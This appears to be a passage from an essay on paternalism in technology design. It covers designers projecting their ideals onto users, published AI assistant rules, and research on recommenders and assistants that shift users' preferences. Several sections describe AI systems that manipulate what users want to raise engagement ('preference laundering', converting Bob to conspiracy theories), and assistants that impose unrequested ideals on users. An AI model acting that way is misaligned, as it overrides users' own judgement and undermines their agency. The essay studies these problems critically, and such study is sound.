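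Some evidence from outside the laboratory task points the same way, though. Ambuehl and colleagues asked their German participants about taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay, and about limits on high-interest loans in Germany. People who had been stricter with strangers' money were more in favour of all four measures. Smokers were less likely to support the tobacco tax, and frequent binge drinkers the alcohol tax, which is consistent with people projecting their ideals. These correlations have other possible explanations, since non-smokers may also know more about the harm tobacco does. The researchers also cite work on professional financial advisers, who tend to steer clients towards the investments they choose for themselves. These advisers are probably the closest parallel to a product team, since they have both training and data.

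Working in a team helps designers notice their own assumptions only if its members differ. If everyone on the team goes to bed early, nobody will object when someone calls midnight scrolling a waste of time. A trial will not expose the assumption either if the team measures success by how much less people scroll at midnight.

### Interfering less with people who know more

Some designers interfere because they think users don't know the facts. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) studied this with a choice between a sure sum of money and a lottery. The person choosing did not know the exact odds but could first watch the lottery run a number of times. The designer knew the odds and could either let the person choose or impose one of the options. Designers intervened over 60% less often when the person had full knowledge.

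Grossmann describes the designer's thinking with a simple formula:

value of an option = φ × U + (1 − φ) × V

Here U is 1 if the designer would pick the option herself and 0 if not, V is 1 if the user would pick it and 0 if not, and φ is the weight the designer gives to her own taste. If users never make mistakes, the designer gains by imposing her own choice only when φ is at least one half. Mistakes make freedom of choice less attractive to her, so she may interfere even when φ is below one half.

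In a second experiment, Grossmann told designers which option the user preferred. Designers weighed the user's preference and their own about equally when deciding what to impose. They also favoured the safe option more than their own preferences could explain. When designer and user both preferred the sure sum, designers imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed the lottery in only 52.2%.

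People who choose for others may consider what is proper to choose for someone else and which option nobody is likely to regret, as well as what they would choose for themselves. A designer who happily watches videos at midnight might still give everyone else a strict bedtime, because few users will complain that an app helped them get to sleep on time.

The designers could also decide how much information the user received. Most informed him, and they told him just as much when they could also intervene. The minority who withheld information were more likely to intervene. They also tended to believe that an uninformed user's mistakes would lead him to the option they favoured.

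In the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, many designers removed options even though the strangers choosing among them already knew exactly what each one paid. Giving users information seems to satisfy a designer who thinks they are ignorant, but not one who dislikes what they want. Showing a phone's owner how many hours she scrolled last week addresses only the concern of a designer who thought she didn't know.

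### Finding the true self in the desire one approves of

A phone designer who disapproves of scrolling would probably say that the owner, deep down, doesn't want to scroll, rather than admit to disapproving. Experiments suggest that people have trouble separating what they disapprove of from what someone else, deep down, doesn't want. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that observers tend to see a person's "true self" in the behaviour they consider good, so observers with different values disagree about what that self is like.

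Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, explains the finding with three cases about a woman called Sandra. In the first, she is an unwilling heroin addict. Most people think that her craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by saying that she rejects it. In the second, Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because all her friends use it. People tend to think that this aversion belongs to her true self, even though she rejects it. In the third, nothing good or bad is at stake. Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study another. Knobe reports that most people see the urge as more truly hers than the considered judgement.

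These findings are about how people judge others, so Frankfurt could still be right about which desires are a person's own. But they are a reason to be cautious when guessing at someone's second-order desires. A designer who already thinks scrolling is bad for people will find "She doesn't really want to scroll" convincing, even without evidence that she wants to stop.

A man who always falls asleep at ten may wish he could stay up and play games with his friends. Like the phone's owner, he has a desire he would rather not have, but few designers would build a phone to keep him awake. A team that would serve the higher desire only when it favours sleep is following its own ideal, not the user's. The designers in Cologne showed some of this one-sidedness. When strangers said they were *too* patient and regretted it, designers relaxed the restrictions but, according to Ambuehl and colleagues,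 seemed unwilling to make anyone take money sooner.

Asking more people what users "really" want will not stop a designer from substituting his own ideals for theirs if those people share his values. What a phone's owner has said about her scrolling is better evidence of what she wants than any number of colleagues' intuitions. The risk of this substitution is greatest with users who have said nothing, because the designer then has only intuition to go on.

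### When the company's goal becomes the user's

Companies usually gain from the decisions they make about their users, unlike the students in Cologne, who gained nothing from their decisions about strangers. A company that wants people to open its app every day can probably find something they want that daily use would serve, such as learning Spanish or keeping in touch with friends. It can then present its daily reminder as help with that goal. This is commercial substitution, and it is hard to challenge because the description may well be true of many users. But the company chose the goal because it was good for retention, and would lose interest in it if that changed.

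Ambuehl and colleagues mention the investment company Vanguard, which has argued that financial advisers should supply "discipline and reason" to emotional clients. This may be good advice, since people who sell in a panic often lose money. But an adviser whose fee is a percentage of the client's investments also earns more if the client doesn't sell, so advice not to sell doesn't show whether the adviser is thinking of the client's savings or of the fee. The adviser's motive is easier to judge when the two conflict, for example when the client would do better to sell some shares and pay off a debt.

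A phone company that cares about its users' sleep should make them wait to open its own video app as well as its rivals', and should not use the wait to advertise another of its services. The makers of a language app should be pleased when a learner becomes fluent and cancels her subscription.

Companies can also substitute their goals for users' by withholding information. Grossmann calls it "paternalism by omission" when designers keep people uninformed because those people's mistakes lead to the outcome the designers prefer. A company that profits when people lose track of time has a reason to bury the screen-time figures in a menu. Its employees may sincerely believe that retention is good for users. If their bonuses depend on retention, they will hear plenty of arguments for that belief and have little reason to test them.

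### Written rules for AI assistants

Companies that make AI assistants publish rules for how their models should treat users, so outsiders can read some of these designers' judgements. OpenAI announced a revision of its rules, called the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. New guidance also covers how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to work out what a user prefers.

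*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency and risks paternalism when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". But OpenAI doesn't want models to follow instructions blindly either, and says they should consider how a user might react to more information or to a chance to think again. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

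OpenAI makes modest use of the economists' idea of a better-informed self here, as a source of questions for the actual user to answer. This avoids much of the trouble with latent preferences, because users can say so if the model is wrong about them.

Someone still has to decide which requests an assistant should question. An angry email is an easy example because most people can imagine regretting one. But a tenant who has been too polite to her landlord for years might regret not sending one. If an assistant questions angry messages and lets meek ones through, it is applying somebody's view of good character. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

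OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of the good, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). But the company still sets limits that users can't change, and not only for their benefit. *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the rules, listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three aims, along with empowering users and preventing serious harm. Any business has such an aim, and OpenAI was open about it, but it means that a user who gets a cautious answer about her health can't be sure the caution is for her sake.

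Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows more judgement about what is good for a user. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and not to encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference.

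Suppose a woman who has said she wants more sleep asks an assistant for company at one in the morning, for the tenth night running. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant could remind her of what she said and then keep talking if she wished. Claude would probably do much the same, but Anthropic has also asked it to consider whether she would endorse the habit on reflection. A good friend would consider that too, but a friend knows her, while an assistant that has to guess is likely to rely on ideals it acquired from its designers.

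Researchers have to measure separately how assistants behave in practice. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet its revised Model Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### What people ask of AI, and who may define flourishing

A few companies write the rules for how AI treats people, and this matters more because people disagree about what those rules should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined 1,500 answers from an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Each person had written a few sentences telling an AI system how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as expert consensus, a range of viewpoints, or facts that others might find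 offensive.

People disagreed most about designers' efforts to protect or care for them. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, some of whom considered them censorship. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of respondents rejected AI that influences its users, while fewer than 1% asked for it. Many of the objectors wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". The true share of objectors could be lower, because the researchers put complaints about political bias in the same category, or higher, because the survey didn't ask about influence and most people wrote only about 40 words. Two people who sorted the answers independently agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Some respondents wanted guidance, including one who hoped that AI would "guide every human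 being in a good way".

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalistic if a system contains hidden assumptions about the good life and pushes people towards a few approved values in the name of benevolence. To prevent this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

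By this test, the phone's owner has consented if she turned on the delay herself. It is much less clear that someone who left a default setting on has consented. Even when a user chooses a goal, the designer decides much of what it means. Laukkonen and colleagues note that researchers count health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing. If the phone's owner asks for help to flourish and then stays up until one talking to her lonely brother, she loses sleep but looks after a relationship. A designer who programs the phone to interrupt her has decided that her sleep matters more.

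Laukkonen and colleagues propose that many institutions and communities oversee AI systems, so that no single company defines flourishing for everyone. This would limit the damage any one designer's ideals could do. But a school or a church can project its ideals onto users as easily as a company can, and its members may find it harder to leave than to change phones. Members of a community also disagree with each other, so a user would still need a way to tell her phone that, for example, she wants to put her brother first tonight.

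## When the machine changes the desires it is meant to serve

A delay that runs every night for six months can change how a phone's owner feels about scrolling, as well as how much she scrolls. If it does, the designer can't judge the delay simply by whether it fits her wishes, because the delay has helped to shape them.

### How a guess can make itself true

Suppose the designer of a video feed guesses from a few taps that a new user likes cookery clips, so the feed shows her more of them. She gets to know the presenters, tries a recipe and starts to look forward to the next clip. After a few months she does like cookery clips, and her viewing records confirm the guess. But the guess may have been wrong when the designer made it, and if the designer had guessed gardening, the records might have confirmed that instead.

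The same can happen with a second-order desire. A designer assumes that a man who scrolls happily after his late shift would like to scroll less. Every night his phone makes him wait before he can scroll, and it congratulates him whenever his weekly total falls. Six months later he thinks of scrolling as a vice and says sincerely that he is glad of the help. The company takes his answer as evidence that he wanted to scroll less from the start.

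Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour and preference influence each other. People do what they like, and they also come to like what they do and what they find easy. So a nudge may change preferences even when its defenders say it only affects behaviour.

Companies can gain from changing what users want, since users who are easier to predict or please are better for business. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of what its users want, so that it seems to be serving them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software trained to maximise engagement may learn to change users if doing so raises engagement.

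### Thirty users before, seventy after

Suppose 100 people buy a phone that steers them towards being asleep by eleven. Beforehand, 30 of them endorse that goal. Six months later, 70 do. The numbers are invented, and to keep things simple, the original 30 have all stuck to their view, so 40 people have come round and 30 have rejected the goal throughout. The company could use any of three rules to decide whom to steer:

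| Judge by | Steer | Do not steer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier view | 30 | 70, including the 40 who came round | None |
| The later view | 70, including the 40 who came round | 30 | None |
| Only where both views agree | 30 | 30 | The 40 who came round |

Judging by the earlier view gives the company no credit for changing anyone's mind. But it also holds the 40 to an opinion they have given up, perhaps because they found they feel much better after a full night's sleep. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to people's past preferences become less aligned with them as people and societies change.

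One reason to go by users' later view is that they now have to live with the delay and know what it is like. But this rule permits any steering that wins people over. If a more insistent phone would have persuaded 90 people, the rule would favour that phone. The company also can't consult later views before the launch, and can only forecast how persuasive its product will be.

Requiring both views to agree is the most cautious rule, but it doesn't settle what to do about the 40 people who changed their minds. Their phones must either have the delay or not. If the company leaves it off when in doubt, that has the same effect on them as following the earlier view.

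The totals also don't show who changed their mind. They would be the same if all 70 original objectors had come to support the goal and all 30 original supporters had turned against it. If the company surveyed only people who still used the feature, support could rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 57 of the 70 objectors switched it off, the 30 supporters would make up 70% of the 43 remaining users. The company therefore has to follow the same 100 people and compare them with similar people whose phones don't steer them. If support in the comparison group rose from 30% to 45% over the same months, the steering would account for only about 25 of the 40 extra supporters.

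Some people may also give different answers on different days without changing their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests giving changes of mind more weight when they are "legitimate", and using methods that tolerate noise when answers only fluctuate. To do this, a company would first have to distinguish legitimate changes from fluctuations.

Sugden's objection to Sunstein about Thomas, whose view of his operation depended on how his doctor described it, applies here too. The 40 may endorse an early night only while the phone keeps reminding them of it. The company could test this by turning the steering off for a month and asking again. People who still endorsed the goal would have changed in a lasting way, but that wouldn't show the change was good for them.

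### Penalising a feed for changing its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers forecast such changes before they release a recommender, the software that chooses what a feed shows. They start with a model of the user. A list of numbers, u, represents her preferences, another list, x, represents an item such as a video, and multiplying the two together gives the item's value to her:

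value = u · x

At each step, a user sees a small selection of items and is more likely to pick those she values more. A neural network uses the items she has been shown and the choices she has made to estimate her preferences at the next step. The designer trains it by checking whether those preferences would have led to the choice she actually made. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer lets it offer items to a user simulated by the network, adds the simulated choice to her history, and repeats.

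The designer then needs something to compare the forecast with. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences the user started with and the preferences she would have developed if the feed had shown her items at random. They call the changes under a random feed "natural" shifts. They would have liked to know how a person's preferences would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely among it, but nobody has data on such people.

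Finally, they change what the recommender maximises. It is rewarded for how well each item suits three equally weighted sets of preferences: the user's current ones, her original ones, and those she would have had with a random feed. If it makes her love something she used to dislike, it scores higher on her current preferences but lower on the other two.

They tested this on simulated users, because only with simulated users could they know the true preferences. In the simulation, people with certain tastes chose more predictably, which gave the recommender a reason to move everyone towards those tastes. The scores below show how much value three recommenders delivered:

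| Judged by | Maximises immediate engagement | Maximises long-term engagement | Long-term, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement satisfied users' changed preferences but gave them nothing they would originally have valued. The penalty prevented most of this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might consider it large.

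A real designer would have to rely on the learned model, which overestimated the worse recommender's score. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the model, it estimated a total score of 7.17 for the one without the penalty, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The designer could therefore use the model to identify the better recommender, but not to judge how bad the worse one was.

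These results show that the method can work in a simulation its inventors built to contain the problem. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs, their friends and much else that the simulation left out. A random feed isn't very natural either, since it still draws on the company's catalogue.

A more basic difficulty is that the penalty applies to unfamiliar changes even when the user wants them. The phone's owner wishes she did not want to scroll. If a few months of delays weakened her urge, the method would probably penalise the phone, even though she was hoping for that change.

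### Changes people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to Carroll's method and others like it. Two people can use the same feed and undergo the same change of taste, and one may welcome it while the other would have hated the idea. The designer can't tell these two people apart from their behaviour or from an analysis of what caused the change. Ashton and Franklin argue that the designer has to know the users' second-order desires.

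Suppose two people dislike mushrooms, and one of them wishes he didn't because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that got him to like mushrooms would help him, but it shouldn't change the tastes of the other person, who is content to dislike them.

However, a designer who asks users what they wish they didn't like won't necessarily learn what they want to give up. Ashton and Franklin call something a person likes but wishes she didn't like a "guilty pleasure", and point out that having one doesn't imply wanting to be rid of it. Someone may be slightly ashamed of enjoying bad films and have no intention of giving them up.

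People also care how their desires change. The phone's owner might be happy to lose interest in videos because she had found something better to do, but furious to learn that her phone had been making them stutter on purpose. This helps answer a counterexample to Ashton and Franklin's argument. If an app got the mushroom-hater to like mushrooms by falsely telling him that they prevent colds, it would have manipulated him into a desire he wanted to have. Ashton and Franklin could reply that he wanted to like mushrooms but not to be lied to, and that the designer has to respect both wishes.

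They suggest asking users for consent in advance. Film ratings already warn viewers about a film's content, and a recommender that could predict its effect on someone's tastes could warn her about that too. It could also show her what it had inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that was really her taste or a passing phase.

But a machine can change second-order desires too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might first change what its users want to want, and then change their tastes with their approval. They expect this to be harder, because a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but it might take a chronic illness to change her wish to be healthy. They leave open how hard it would be for software. In the example of the 100 phone owners, the 40 who came round changed a second-order desire, and six months of small reminders might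 be enough to cause such a change.

Designers can ask users what they want before a device starts to shape their desires, but this avoids the problem only for a user's first device. A twenty-five-year-old on her fifth phone has a view about screen time that her previous four phones helped to form.

### Eight ways to decide which preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. If the assistant is trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than improving her diet. She would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

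To compare possible rules, they give each state of mind a person could reach its own "reward function", which scores everything the machine might do. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. If he did become a believer, though, he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100, because the converted Bob does. By the third exposure, a machine that adds up the scores gets a higher total by converting him than by not doing so.

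They examined eight rules, and each one fails somewhere:

| The machine serves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | It converts Bob if it has at least three steps to work with |
| Those the user ends up with | It converts Bob even if it has only one step, since the original Bob's view never counts |
| Those the user starts with | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one, and pulls him back if he changes his mind |
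| Those the user would have had without the machine | It can't help people improve on the way they would have developed anyway, and may still influence them badly |
| Preferences at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop | It can often do nothing at all |
| Preferences at the next moment only | It may offer clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later |
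| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set, and serving it may still change the user |
| Every set the user could come to have, so that none is worse served than with no machine | It can often do nothing at all |

A machine that serves only a user's starting preferences can still have a reason to change them. One example is the case of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. To serve his starting preferences, the machine will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

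The last rule in the table is similar to the rule of steering only where the user's earlier and later views agree, but it is stricter because it also counts views the user could have reached but never did. A delay would have to suit the phone's owner as she is now, as she might be if she gave up on sleep, and as she might be if she gave up on phones, and few delays would suit all three.

Carroll and colleagues add that the formal structure of a case may not show which influences are acceptable. If the same numbers described a man whom a machine had led to something worthwhile, many readers would approve of its influence on him. The model also cannot directly represent a person's wishes about being influenced, which Ashton and Franklin consider essential. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved these problems.

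### Judging by the person at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want, and propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being while meeting five conditions. It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should endorse the course of events on reflection. The system should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, and the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran call these conditions "meta-preferences", but they are the designer's rules for the system, and the user may have different wishes.

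They define reflective endorsement by looking back from the end:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, θ_T is the person's preferences at that time, and D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by those preferences. The system passes if her dissatisfaction is at most a tolerance, ε. Using her later preferences has some merit, because people often resent a piano lesson at the time and are grateful for it later.

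A machine that successfully manipulates its user also passes the test. If it turns Bob into a contented believer, he looks back without regret, and the more thoroughly it converts him, the better it scores. Sunstein saw the same danger in judging nudges by what people think afterwards, and quoted the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero "loved Big Brother". He still thinks later approval matters, since requiring it rules out any nudge that leaves people unhappy. But later approval can't show that a nudge people have come to like was the right one.

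It may also approve of either choice, as it did for Thomas, who would have been content with or without his operation. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) describes the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be glad of whichever choice they made.

Kanwal and Tran can reply that their other conditions would stop the manipulator. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would make his beliefs less accurate, and might exceed the limit on changing his preferences. This reply works well for Bob but less well for the phone, because a designer can slowly make someone ashamed of scrolling without telling her anything false. The limit on influence also compares her average expected preferences with what they would be under some other system, so, as written, it would measure no influence from a machine that was equally likely to push her far in either direction.

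The limit also depends on that other system. For an educational program, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor, because all learning would look like interference if compared with no teaching. They concede that doing nothing is an unsuitable comparison when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The proposal leaves the comparison, the tolerance and the limit for somebody to choose.

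### Preferences that people have tried out

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, still defend some nudges, but they reject approval after the fact as a justification. For example, researchers had proposed smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and reported that customers were just as satisfied. But plate size also suggests how much it is proper to eat, so the small plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and the customers' satisfaction doesn't show which happened.

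Fabian and Dold would rely on "agentic" preferences, which people form by trying to be a certain kind of person, noticing how it feels and how others react, adjusting, and trying again. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut may find that she loves astrochemistry but keeps skipping the gym. If skipping it upsets her, perhaps she should find another sport, but if it doesn't, she may be better suited to research on the ground.

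They list seven signs that a preference is agentic. The person has reached it through choice, feedback and reflection. It serves some larger goal and fits the rest of her identity. She acts on it repeatedly, no longer has to think about doing so, needs little willpower, and finds that it feels about as good as she expected. A preference needn't show every sign. Most people's taste in music would show many of them, but a school-leaver's choice of degree would not, because she has had no chance to try it out.

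On this view, a nudge is justified if the designer establishes, before introducing it, that people have an agentic preference and that a bias is keeping them from acting on it. An experiment could compare what people choose without the bias, with the bias, and with both the bias and the nudge. The bias should lead them to choices they feel bad about, and the nudge should restore the choices they made without the bias. Alternatively, the designer could explain the bias and ask people to agree to the nudge in advance. A phone company might find users who had happily settled into going to bed early, show that autoplay was keeping them up, and only then offer to delay autoplay for them.

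This order of events breaks the loop, because the evidence predates the steering. But it does not help the phone's owner much. She needs willpower to go to bed early and rarely manages it, whereas she scrolls every night without effort or thought. By those signs, scrolling looks more like her agentic preference than sleep does. But she regrets scrolling, so Fabian and Dold would probably say that she has no agentic preference yet. They advise nudgers to wait until people have resolved any conflict between their agentic preferences themselves, and the same caution seems to apply to her. Their defence works best for users who have already worked out how they want to live, and those users probably need less help.

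It also becomes harder to apply over time. A user who has spent years with a phone that steers her behaviour has formed her preferences by trial and error, but some of the feedback came from the phone.

### What teachers and friends do

People change each other's desires all the time. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle, who thought that moral education should train what children want as well as what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that coming to love a partner, a friend or a child can radically reshape whom and what a person cares about. If changing someone's desires were wrong in itself, it would be wrong to teach a child to enjoy reading, or to keep taking a reluctant friend to the opera until he liked it.

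So a designer can't be at fault merely because users come to want something new. But a phone differs from a friend. A friend who thinks someone should go to bed earlier can explain why, and that person can argue back and sometimes change the friend's mind. The friend doesn't test many versions of himself to see which has the most effect. Schools have more power over children than friends have over each other, but pupils have several teachers, who disagree, and the pupils eventually leave school.

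A phone that gets someone to sleep may do her more good than friends who keep her out until three. But her friends have different ideas about how she should live, whereas a company that adds the same delay to millions of phones pushes all their owners the same way. After a few years, those owners may have trouble finding anyone whose view of scrolling the delay hasn't affected.

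## Acting on a profile of the user: personalised nudges and AI assistants

A company could avoid pushing millions of people the same way by giving each phone its own settings. The phone would keep a user profile, an estimate of its owner's traits, goals and preferences, and adjust its nudges to fit. The woman who wishes she didn't want to scroll would get a delay, and the man who scrolls happily after a late shift would not.

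### Choice engines

Uniform nudges often reach the wrong people. Sunstein (2024) says that some people would pay not to receive reports on their household's energy use, and thinks that sending the reports only to those who want them and would benefit could do a lot more good. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people without that problem, who disliked the labels.

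Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers overcome missing information and biases that lead them to harm their future selves. For example, someone who stays up watching videos may be tired the next day. Because people care about different things, he insists on a high degree of personalisation and freedom of choice. He also warns that self-interested companies might use the same systems to exploit people's biases. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the engines might have biases of their own.

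In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein later considers a broader version of the proposal, in which the law authorises or even requires engines that might nudge or oblige consumers to take account of costs to other people. Steering someone for other people's sake isn't paternalism, though, so a designer would need to defend it on grounds other than that person's second-order desires.

Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can preserve people's autonomy and respect their dignity. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that an engine's "greatest danger is that it works". Liberals in the tradition of Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice by arguing that the chooser knows best. That defence would fail if a machine knew more than the chooser did about her biases and what she will want next year, even if she remained free to ignore the machine. Probably no machine knows this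 much, but people may defer to one that only seems to.

Koralus doubts that such an engine would be working on its user's behalf. A health agency can put a gruesome warning on a cigarette packet, but hardly anyone would buy an assistant that showed them warnings they disliked. Koralus underrates people's willingness to restrain themselves. Most participants in Allcott's phone experiment set limits on their phone use without being paid to. But they chose those limits themselves, and fewer might have accepted an engine that chose for them.

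His objection about accountability is stronger. When everyone sees the same label, people can compare notes and complain about it. If everyone gets a different nudge, the only experience they share may be a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". Koralus thinks such a notice would be as useless as a cookie banner. A woman whose phone makes her wait twenty minutes may never learn that her neighbour has to wait only one. Sunstein himself says that officials must be transparent about nudges, and personalisation makes this harder.

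Koralus worries most about what people stop learning. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a final-salary pension, so it was sensible to accept whatever their employer offered without much thought. That habit became a bad one when the schemes changed. Automatic enrolment deals with the present problem but may leave people no better at noticing the next change. An AI system involved in most decisions would spread this effect far beyond pensions. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions, so someone who seldom makes them may become less able to judge the system's advice or decide whether to keep using it.

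He would rather build assistants that ask questions. On his account, a judgement is a person's own if she would still hold it after considering the questions she ought to consider, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium". He imagines a hurried customer of a food delivery service who usually orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would choose the same if he thought longer. The service shows him a large sign with the most popular dishes in his area. The customer fears missing out and orders one. The sign contained nothing false and concealed nothing, but it led him to a choice he wouldn't stand by on reflection.

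Koralus's model for an AI assistant is the philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions and doesn't mind if the student ends up disagreeing. Phrasing a message as a question is not enough, because questions can manipulate too. A phone prompt that reads "Do you really want to waste another hour?" conveys an opinion. "What were you hoping to do tonight?" is closer to what he has in mind. He also wants users to own and control their assistants, which should be private enough to protect freedom of thought.

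This would suit the nineteen-year-old who hasn't yet worked out how to spend her nights. It does less for the woman who has already thought about scrolling and decided against it, since at eleven at night she needs help acting on her decision. The designer's ideals also still influence the user. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide which questions come up, and an assistant that asks about sleep every night but never about friendship is steering the user.

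### From screenshots to motives

An assistant needs to know something about its user, whether it asks her questions or steers her. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Behavior Latticing*, that tries to work out why people do what they do on their computers. They argue that an assistant that knows only what a user does will help her do more of it, for instance by finishing homework she had hoped to learn from.

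The system takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and one AI model describes what she is doing. Another looks through a day's descriptions for actions that conflict or recur, and proposes a motive for each group. It then does the same with the motives from several days, to separate lasting tendencies from passing ones. If someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline, the system might infer that she enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

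An action can belong to several groups. Juggling administrative tasks suggests a tendency to take on too much if the user has also volunteered for extra duties, but it suggests "productive procrastination" if more important work is waiting. A good observer needs this flexibility, but it also means that much of each conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about people.

Nine people let Zhao and colleagues' system watch them for at least four days, then rated its statements about them and those of an earlier system that mostly reports facts, such as which timer a person uses. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the new system's statements much deeper (an average of 1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. One user in a later test said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same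 conclusion. Such reactions call for some caution, because people also recognise themselves in horoscopes.

For the later test, the researchers connected the profiles to an AI agent called Dawn and recruited 12 more people. Dawn and a second agent, which was given only the details of the task, each proposed ways to help with tasks the system had seen participants doing. For one participant's report on AI and social media, the second agent offered to write an outline. The participant's profile suggested that she switched to social media when work felt uncertain, so Dawn offered to divide the report into small steps with breaks between them. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated Dawn's proposals 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs and the second agent's 3.84. They rated the two equally useful in the short term.

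The participants judged for themselves what they needed, which is the right test for a machine meant to serve their goals. But they were mostly rating proposals, and nobody checked a month later whether the small steps had helped.

The profiles went wrong when they judged behaviour instead of describing it. One participant often cooked with friends, and the system inferred that this was in tension with his research and harming it. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He decided that the tension was real but nothing was wrong with it. The system had imposed an ideal, that work should come before cooking with friends, which briefly made him doubt his own and might have led a less confident person to cook less.

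The system could also mistake temporary behaviour for a lasting trait. It observed one woman only during her spring break, and several of its conclusions described her as she was that week. Another participant found some of the conclusions "dramatized".

Zhao and colleagues raise the danger of paternalism. They think an assistant needs some sense of direction, or it will only reinforce what a user already does, but they note that AI systems often state subjective judgements authoritatively. They suggest involving the user by letting her edit the proposed help or start with her own idea and have the system refine it. This would have protected the cook, who knew at once that the judgement was wrong. It protects people less well when a description is so flattering or plausible that they accept it without much thought.

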